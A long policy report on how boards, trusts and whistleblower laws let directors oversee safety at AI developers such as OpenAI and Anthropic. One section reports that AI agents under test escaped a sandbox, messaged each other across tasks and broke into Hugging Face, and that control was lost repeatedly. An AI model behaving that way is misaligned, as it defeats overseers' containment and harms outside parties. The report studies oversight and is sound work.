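New legislation has made some AI risks a matter of legal compliance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework now breaks state law. In the hypothetical case of the skipped safety review, a director who knew that the framework required the review and deliberately let the launch stand would be letting the company act illegally.

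This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If the framework requires a review before every release, skipping one is a violation. But if reviews are required only "where appropriate", management can argue that it used its judgment, and the lapse becomes a matter of business risk, for which directors are less likely to be held liable. The company may also amend the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

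### Officers must report upward too

The doctrine applied only to directors until 2023, when the Delaware Court of Chancery extended it to officers, the senior executives below the board, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. The case concerned David Fairhurst, who headed human resources at McDonald's. According to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*, his job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace", and stockholders accused him of letting sexual harassment spread.

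The decision requires officers to try in good faith to gather information about their own part of the company, and to deal with red flags or report them upward. At an AI developer, an officer in charge of safety who learned that a launch had gone ahead without its review could not lawfully keep quiet in bad faith just because the chief executive wanted the launch. The decision does not impose the same duty on the engineers who work for that officer.

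The board usually decides whether to enforce the duty against an officer. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reported that the court dismissed the whole suit in March 2023, less than two months after the ruling on officers. Once the claims against the directors had failed, the board could decide whether to sue Fairhurst. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers for the same reason. A board can therefore threaten to sue an officer who has hidden a safety problem, but it will not sue if it never discovers what the officer did or prefers to ignore it.

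### What a director can demand to see

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law gives any director the right to examine the company's books and records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director", so directors don't have to wait for management's reports. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery for a quick ruling, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

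Delaware courts have called directors' access to company information "essentially unfettered". In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery listed the main exceptions, mostly about legal advice. Directors can agree in advance to limit their access, the board can openly form a committee that takes confidential advice, and a company can withhold advice from a director who has clearly become its opponent. In a 2020 decision about the office company WeWork, the court added that management cannot decide on its own to withhold the company's legal advice from directors.

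Delaware adopted a narrower definition of books and records in 2025, chiefly to limit what stockholders can demand. The change probably matters less to directors, because courts have also based directors' access on their duties to the company.

In the hypothetical case, a director asked for the review file and the company's lawyers promised her a summary instead. Under Section 220(d), she has a good argument that she is entitled to the file itself. But even a quick court case may take weeks, and the model would be on sale in the meantime. Suing her own company would probably also upset her colleagues.

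California's rule for nonprofits is simpler. Section 6334 of its Corporations Code gives every director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation "the absolute right at any reasonable time" to inspect and copy records of every kind, and to inspect the corporation's physical property. The OpenAI Foundation is based in California but is a Delaware nonprofit, so its directors cannot count on this section.

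A similar California section for business corporations, 1602, includes the records of subsidiaries. By its terms, it also covers companies from other states that have their main office in California. It would therefore apply to OpenAI Group and Anthropic, but Delaware courts may not accept that. In *JUUL Labs v. Grove* (2020), the Court of Chancery held that Delaware law alone governs what a stockholder of a Delaware company can inspect, and a company could make the same argument against a director.

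Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are directors of the OpenAI Foundation but only observers on the OpenAI Group's board, so section 220(d) gives them no right to inspect the Group's records. They can demand to see the Foundation's records, but to see records that only the Group holds, they may have to rely on the Foundation's power over the Group or on whatever access the companies have agreed to give them.

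These sections cover documents and, in California, buildings and equipment, but none gives a director the right to interview staff. A director can still ask an engineer to talk, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from employees. But a single director cannot normally order the engineer to answer. The full board can, through its authority over management, and it can delegate that power to a committee. Access to staff matters for safety because a file may show when testing stopped but not who stopped it or why.

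### Accounting complaints

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the best-known legal route from employees to directors. Section 301 requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of their concerns. Congress gave this job to a committee of independent directors, rather than to management, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

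This rule covers Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and, since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic. It does not cover OpenAI, which has no listed stock. It also does not cover safety as such. An Anthropic engineer could use the channel to report that the company had recorded revenue too early, but the law would not require Anthropic to accept a report there that testers had missed a dangerous capability. A company can choose to accept safety complaints through the same channel.

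Section 806 of the same act covers somewhat more. It prohibits retaliation against employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, including to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. An engineer punished for reporting that the company told investors about safety tests it never ran could have a claim, but one punished for reporting a dangerous launch that the company described accurately probably would not.

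A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers larger remedies, but the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It therefore does not protect an employee who tells only a director.

### What California requires for AI safety

SB 53 extends the idea of section 301 to catastrophic risk. It requires a large developer to provide a process for certain employees to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's safety rules. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more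 than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The process is open only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The safety reviewer in the hypothetical case clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the computers and notices that the tests stopped early may not qualify, and contractors do not, even if they did some of the testing. Companies may open the process to more people, but this law doesn't require them to.

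After an employee makes a report, the company must update that person every month on its investigation and on what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

This is the closest any American law comes to requiring a direct line on AI safety, but management can still run the process, investigate the report and write the response. The law refers to sharing the reports themselves, which suggests that a count of complaints would not be enough, but it doesn't specify how to share them. The exception for accused executives is narrow. If a reviewer accuses the chief executive, the company can withhold the report from the chief executive, but the report still goes to other officers who work for the chief executive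 and may well mention it.

The delay the law allows is also a problem. If the reviewer files her report in the second week of January, just after the launch, the company could wait until the end of March to show it to the directors. By then, people would have been using the model for more than two months. The company may alert the board the same day, but the law doesn't require that, even for an urgent danger.

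SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against covered employees, but the protection depends on whom they tell. The list of recipients includes California's attorney general, federal authorities, "a person with authority over the covered employee", and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention directors. A board has authority over everyone at the company, but it is less clear that a single outside director does. A reviewer who emails a director might therefore have weaker protection than one who writes to her own manager, unless she can persuade a court that the director qualifies.

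If a covered employee sues and shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. If she wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees. These rules help employees only after they have been harmed, and getting a job back through a lawsuit is slow, especially for someone who works in a field that changes quickly.

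Other employees in California can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older, more general law that protects people who report violations of state or federal law. SB 53 made it a violation of state law for a developer to breach its published framework, so the engineer who maintains the computers could be protected for reporting a breach to her manager. She has no legal right, however, to use the anonymous process.

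### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it close to California's law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act does not require an employee channel to the board, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike California's section 1102.5, it can protect an employee who reports a dangerous launch that breaks no law.

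Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, violations of law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. It would stop employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights. It would cover reports made within the company as well as to the government, but would not require anyone to tell the board about them.

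The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, and they can report to a public authority without first telling the company. If a company treats someone badly after they report, it must prove that the report was not the reason. However, the directive does not require reports to reach the board, and an engineer employed in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

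Europe addresses boards more directly through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a developer to decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether its handling of large-scale risks works. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

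This commitment does not depend on an employee complaining. If the assessors look at every launch, they can find a skipped review even when every reviewer is too frightened to report it. But as Gomez and colleagues explain, the code lets the developer choose who does the assessing and how to organize it. An assessor whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive could satisfy the reporting requirement and still have good reason to judge the launch leniently.

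## Powers that boards and trustees hold over management at AI developers

No American law requires an AI developer to have a board committee that can stop the release of a model. OpenAI has one, and the company's promises to two state attorneys general now protect the committee's powers. Anthropic relies on a trust that elects most of its directors. Directors at the other large developers have only a board's ordinary powers, and at Meta and SpaceX they can use those powers against the chief executive only as long as he allows it.

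### How OpenAI's safety committee separated from the chief executive

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices and advise the full board. Its members were Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three outside directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was therefore helping to judge practices for which he was responsible.

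When the review ended in September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC a permanent oversight committee, and Altman left it. Kolter became the chair, and the members included D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and that the company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. This arrangement left management with considerable control over what the committee heard.

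The board had set out the committee's authority in a written resolution dated September 15, 2024. OpenAI did not publish the resolution, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called for its release. A board can normally change its own resolutions, so at this stage the committee's power depended on the continuing agreement of a board that included Altman.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

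OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave state attorneys general a chance to make the committee's powers harder to remove, because they supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent. To keep California from objecting to the plan, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware set similar conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes.

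The memorandum keeps the SSC at the Foundation and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it to go ahead. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, which ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. The committee can therefore hold back a model if it thinks the requirements were too weak, even if management shows that the model met all of them.

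The company's charter must also require its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they may not weigh stockholders' financial interests in these decisions. A director who voted for a risky release because a delay would cost a billion dollars in sales would violate the charter.

That would be hard to prove. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. A director can sincerely argue that an early release serves this mission, perhaps because the model will help doctors or a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. The memorandum also leaves open which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a later assessment of how OpenAI had kept its promises,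 asked whether the SSC had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

The memorandum bars the SSC's chair from the company's board, so Kolter only observes meetings of the board and its committees. He must receive the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. If management doesn't tell the directors about a skipped safety review, this clause does not entitle him to hear about it either.

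Both states also made it harder to weaken the arrangement quietly. The Foundation must notify California before any material change to the SSC's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a reduction in its right to appoint the company's directors. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, though not the power to veto the change.

Senior company staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet it twice a year. The memorandum doesn't mention meetings between the office and members of the SSC, who would be better placed to say whether management had resisted a safety decision.

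### Access to the company's employees

One promise in Delaware's summary, that the Foundation will have "access to employees of the PBC", sounds like a direct line to employees. The same sentence covers research, intellectual property, AI models and "operational and programmatic support". The Delaware Department of Justice said one aim of its review was to see that the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

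California's full text describes a planned Support and Services Agreement, under which the company must lend the Foundation, free of charge, the employees and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. For example, a Foundation program on AI and disease could borrow engineers to adapt a model. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two organizations about what the Foundation needs. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

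The mission is broad enough for the Foundation to use this right for oversight too. Its board could ask for three experienced safety testers to work for the SSC for six months and, on a plain reading, could insist if management refused. The committee's members are part-time directors with no one to read test results for them, so this would be a large improvement.

But this right only lets one organization obtain services from another. It doesn't entitle an engineer to call a director, or protect her if she does. Management could still choose which testers to lend, and the testers would presumably return to their old managers afterwards. Under this report's definition, the promise creates a direct line only if the Foundation insists on choosing the testers itself and on hearing from them without management in between.

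### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's board would have to make any such demand, and most of its members also sit on the board of the company that would receive it. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would mean almost nothing. The attorneys general responded with annual training in the directors' separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

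The Foundation's finances add to the difficulty. Besides its shares in the company, it holds a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The Foundation would spend the money on charity, so its directors would not gain personally, but they might still think that delaying a release would leave less money for medical research.

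Other stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on ownership figures from October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, a removal that the Foundation opposed would need about 90% of the other stockholders' shares and could not pass without Microsoft. Only the Foundation appoints directors, so the other stockholders could not choose the replacement.

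The SSC's members are more exposed to removal by their fellow directors. The Foundation has no stockholders to elect its board, and a board ordinarily decides who sits on its committees. The memorandum named Kolter as chair only as of the restructuring. It requires his successor to stay off the company's board, but it doesn't guarantee Kolter a term or require the Foundation to give a reason for replacing him. That restriction doesn't apply to the committee's ordinary members, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all joined the company's board under the 2025 plan.

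The attorneys general wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. Paul Christiano filled that role in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board, and Christiano is the second.

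Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his work there will exclude all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses the help of one of the few people who know this work well.

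In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. An SSC member who has published such views will find it harder to approve a release of doubtful safety without comment. However, he has only one vote on the committee and no vote on the company's board.

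### Delayed releases and the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused many other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback.

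In this case, directors changed management's decisions. The requests for more data may matter most, because they show that the committee did not just accept what management first gave it. Kolter did not give the public enough detail to judge how much the delays hurt the company. Management has little reason to resist a three-day delay, so a lack of pushback would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power if it had held up a major model for two months while a competitor released one.

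The Hugging Face attack raised doubts about how much the committee knows between releases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

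Not For Private Gain pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this beforehand. The SSC's authority clearly covers the subject, since the memorandum refers to model "development and deployment". But all the delays Kolter described concerned releases, and these agents were running on unreleased models. A committee that examines a model shortly before launch may have no reason to ask what happened during a test two months earlier. OpenAI later announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack.

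The rules the committee was supposed to apply were also out of date. OpenAI had last revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. It did not set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI then classed a model called Astra as critical for hacking before it had updated the framework.

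OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, and announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In a Ukrainian-language report on Christiano's appointment, Dmytro Sizov (2026) wrote that OpenAI had released Astra the week before, that the SSC has the final say on such releases, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee evidently did not stop Astra. It may have had excellent reasons, but there were no written safeguards for this level when the problem arose, so outsiders have little to compare its decision with.

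Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It rated five as met, including the SSC's power to halt a release, because of Kolter's testimony. It presumed OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as possibly broken, all of which affect oversight: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement that a majority of the company's directors be independent.

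The complaint about resources is the most persuasive. The Foundation had no chief executive, and it had hired people to give away money but, as far as the coalition could tell, nobody to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His description of the nonprofit is strange because its committee can halt a release.

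On independence, the coalition noted that both directors who joined that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to be profiled on its website. OpenAI's board decides for itself whether such a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. A customer can still be a good director, but would find it more awkward to accuse the supplier's chief executive of endangering the public.

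Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and relied on public information. The SSC may have staff, advisers and regular contact with testers that OpenAI has never mentioned. OpenAI was due to publish its first annual report on its mission in the autumn of 2026, and the coalition asked it to state how many people support the committee and how the committee learned of the incidents.

### California's lawsuit

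On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

In the complaint's introduction, the state blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The introduction does not mention the SSC or accuse any director of ignoring a warning. The state sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than for breach of the 2025 memorandum. A court could therefore find OpenAI liable without deciding whether the SSC had done its job.

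The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the SSC should have had many occasions to ask about the testing environment, provided that somebody told it about the incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The committee may have seen far more than the state did, but this allegation is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that was supposed to give the attorney general timely information about the company's operations.

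The California Attorney General also quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the board. OpenAI may find it hard to dismiss the warning as exaggerated, since Christiano, a member of its safety committee, has published it.

No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. Such an order could change the company's testing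 more than the SSC has so far, although it would come long after the attack.

### Anthropic's trust and its directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) influences management through the directors it elects. The four directors it elected are a majority of the seven-member board, so together they can stop a launch or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The trustees cannot do either themselves, and the four directors have the same legal duties as their colleagues and do not take orders from the trust. Trustees who disliked a launch would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the launch could happen before new directors were elected.

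The seven co-founders cannot easily undo the trust's choices, even with 50.1% of the general vote. Under Delaware's usual rule, when one class of stock elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The founders' vote does decide the other three seats, so if the board dismissed Dario Amodei, he and his co-founders would still choose almost half of its members. One of the seven seats can be filled only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which could keep it empty by refusing. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which gives an executive some say over who oversees her.

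As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This protects them from investors, but the public, whose interests they are supposed to protect, cannot replace a trustee who stops paying attention. Anthropic also promised to notify the trust in advance of certain actions that could significantly change the company. These would presumably include a merger, but probably not a decision to shorten a safety test.

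The trust has used its power to elect directors, choosing Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have experience running technology companies, but neither made his career in AI safety. These appointments are weak evidence of what the trust would do in a dispute, because management had no evident reason to oppose them.

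In his 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, noted that Anthropic had not published the trust's full terms, and that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If so, investors who disliked the trust's directors could remove the trust. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders opposed.

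Part of this criticism is now out of date. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has taken effect, and Anthropic had to describe its structure to investors when it went public. The listing also changed who could organize a vote against the trust. If a supermajority of the general vote can still rewrite the trust's powers, outside investors would need the support of the founders, who hold more than half of the vote. The founders would also need support from other shareholders, but less than anyone else would.

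The rest of the criticism still applies. The public has not seen the trust elect or remove a director against management's wishes, and the trustees might hesitate to do so at a company worth about $2 trillion. Like outside directors, they depend on others to tell them what is happening inside the company.

### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, determines much of the information the board and the trust receive. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic writes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards limit them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and then notify the board and the trust.

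Ordinarily, management makes the decision and the directors hear about it afterwards. The directors can still use their general authority to reverse it, but they have to start a dispute. At OpenAI, management needs the SSC's approval for a release, so the committee can delay it just by asking another question. This puts a member who wants to stop the release in a much stronger position.

The RSP reverses the order when a report relies mainly on an argument about marginal risk, in which case the board and the trust must both approve the report. The argument is that releasing a model adds little danger, even though the model may be dangerous, for example because competitors already sell equally capable models. Every developer can make this argument about the others, and all of them can end up releasing models that none would have released alone. It makes sense to require approval from people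 without a financial stake before the company relies on the argument.

Much then depends on who decides whether such an argument is central to a report. Suppose a report gives four pages to Anthropic's own safeguards and two paragraphs to the models that competitors sell. Management could reasonably say that the case for release rests on the safeguards, even if nobody would have approved the release without those two paragraphs. A trustee who suspected this would need to know what people discussed before they wrote the report.

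The trust can also request an external review. This may be its most useful power for active oversight, because an outside reviewer can look at evidence that management left out of the report. The review's usefulness depends on how quickly it happens and whether the reviewer can see the original test results and talk to the testers. A trustee also has to suspect a problem before requesting a review. Staff can report noncompliance under the RSP, and those reports could alert a trustee.

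The board's safety and risk committee is the obvious place to question a Risk Report. Its two members, Liddell and Narasimhan, are outside directors. Narasimhan is a physician whose company must test drugs and convince regulators before selling them, which is useful experience for judging whether a safety case is complete. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they would probably need independent technical help to challenge a report the RSO had already approved.

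### Where founders or stockholders decide

The other developers have no equivalent of the SSC or the LTBT. Their directors can order management to delay a model, as any board can, but they have to consider what happens after a serious dispute with the chief executive.

| Developer | Can the board dismiss the chief executive? | Who can replace the directors afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The Foundation; other stockholders can only remove some of them |
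| Anthropic | Yes, if the trust's four directors agree | The LTBT for four seats; the co-founders' vote decides three |
| Alphabet | Yes | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg, at any time |
| Microsoft | Yes | Stockholders, by ordinary vote |
| SpaceX | Only if Musk's Class B shares support it | Musk |

At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace a board that blocked a launch without waiting for the next annual meeting. Meta's charter currently lets stockholders act by written consent, and he holds a majority of the votes, so he can remove directors and elect others at any time. The directors could dismiss him first, but their successors could reappoint him. SpaceX's directors have even less power over Musk, since they cannot dismiss him without his agreement. They could vote to delay a model from xAI, but they might have no way to punish him if he ignored them.

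Alphabet's directors are in a better position than Meta's to oppose their chief executive, because he does not control their election. If they disagreed with Sundar Pichai about launching a model, each side would need the support of Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The founders sit on the board, so they would hear the argument firsthand, and they might well side with the other directors. But if both founders wanted the launch, the other directors could not block it for long.

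Microsoft's board is the most independent of any one person. No founder can replace the directors, and the chief executive has no special vote. The board still answers to stockholders who mostly want the company to make money, and they could vote out directors who kept delaying profitable products. Microsoft has no rule like the one in OpenAI's charter, which forbids directors to consider stockholders' interests when they decide whether a model is safe.

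## Standing links between directors and staff

Directors can halt a release or dismiss a chief executive only if they learn in time that something is wrong. Some links between directors and staff operate all year, whether or not anyone has complained. Through these links, an auditor or a visiting director asks employees about problems, so a frightened employee does not have to decide whether to report one.

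| Link | Who starts the contact | What reaches directors | Who can obstruct it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Auditors, following a plan the board approves | Findings on whether controls work | Executives who limit access, budgets or pay | Staff time and slower releases |
| Private session with a risk officer | The board, on a schedule | The officer's own view of the risks | An executive who controls the officer's career | An hour or so per meeting |
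| Visits and staff meetings | Directors | First-hand accounts of daily work | Whoever picks the staff | Directors' time, and rumors |
| Employee on the board | Staff, by electing someone | Knowledge of the workplace at every meeting | Other directors, by settling matters beforehand | Conflicts of interest |
| Embedded assessor | An outside organization, by agreement with the company | Independent tests and interviews | The company, through access terms and redactions | Staff time and risk to trade secrets |

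### Internal audit

Internal audit is an in-house team that tests whether the company's controls work and reports the results to the board, usually through the audit committee. The head of the team reports to the board on findings and to an executive on administration, such as expenses and office space.

An executive could use the administrative line to influence the findings, so the head of audit's independence depends heavily on who can hire, pay and dismiss them. Under the 2024 standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, the board authorizes the appointment and any dismissal but only gives management its views on pay, so executives could still reward a lenient auditor. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects audit reports to reach a bank's board without management filtering them. It also says a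 bank that removes its head of audit should generally announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, but AI developers have no supervisor of that kind.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains what a head of audit adds to a risk officer's work. The risk officer tells the board how dangerous a model is, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment, for instance by reporting that the officer's method of measuring risk is flawed.

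Schuett argues for internal audit at AI developers mainly because of incentives. The people who build a model often also test it, and they want to release it. Developers commit in their safety frameworks to pause if their safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are fine. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, interview the participants and read the documents to check whether the company was assessing its safeguards seriously. They could also receive confidential reports from employees.

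In the hypothetical case of the skipped safety review, an auditor would compare the list of launches with the review files and find one file missing. Management would normally see a draft and could reply, but the finding would still go to the audit committee.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows things down and that executives often find informal ways to influence it. Its value also depends on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests that developers teach AI to some auditors and auditing to some AI specialists.

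Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign that any leading developer had an internal audit function. He offers Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail, as a model for auditors' technical work, but does not count it as internal audit. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. No developer has publicly described an internal audit team for AI safety since then.

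The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, but Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic are all listed on Nasdaq, which has no such rule. Large companies usually have internal auditors anyway, but they mostly check accounts and financial controls. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements.

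### What safety auditors would examine

Gomez and colleagues divide what an audit can examine into three levels. Auditors can test the model itself, for example checking whether its refusals hold up against determined users. They can test the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Or they can examine governance, including who approved a release and what the approvers knew.

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance is the cheapest of the three, and its findings last longest because companies seldom change who has authority over what. But it can miss what happens in practice. Before hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, it had risk registers and incident policies but had left known security flaws unrepaired.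 A governance audit would be enough to catch a skipped safety review, but showing that a completed review had used the wrong tests would require a model audit.

The assurance auditors can give the board depends on their access. If they see only policies and organization charts, they can confirm that the company has a rule about safety reviews. They need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow it, and logs and evaluation results to check the tests. Some of this material would be dangerous if stolen, since a thief with a model's weights could run the model without any safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. If management still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance, so that the directors know some material was withheld.

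Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can review the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, and the specialists bring skills and credibility that the company's own team may lack. Auditors who come from the safety team need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design. A small developer could begin by hiring an outside firm for all audit work. The British bank Monzo did this in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

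Audits are hard to time at AI developers. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could reach the public between annual audits. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks, which is up to about half the time between major models. More frequent audits also take time from the engineers who run the safety tests.

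A program could handle the simplest checks, such as comparing each day's launches with the safety team's sign-offs and alerting the auditors when a launch lacks one. This would expose a skipped review within a day, but not a review that somebody signed off without doing. Someone would also have to audit the program.

### Risk officers and private sessions

A chief risk officer is an executive who measures and limits the company's risks, ideally without being responsible for its sales. US banking rules require the risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee says that the officer should be able to meet the board without executive directors present, and that the board should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal.

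The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet periodically with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditors, each separately. Each group can then comment on the others without them present.

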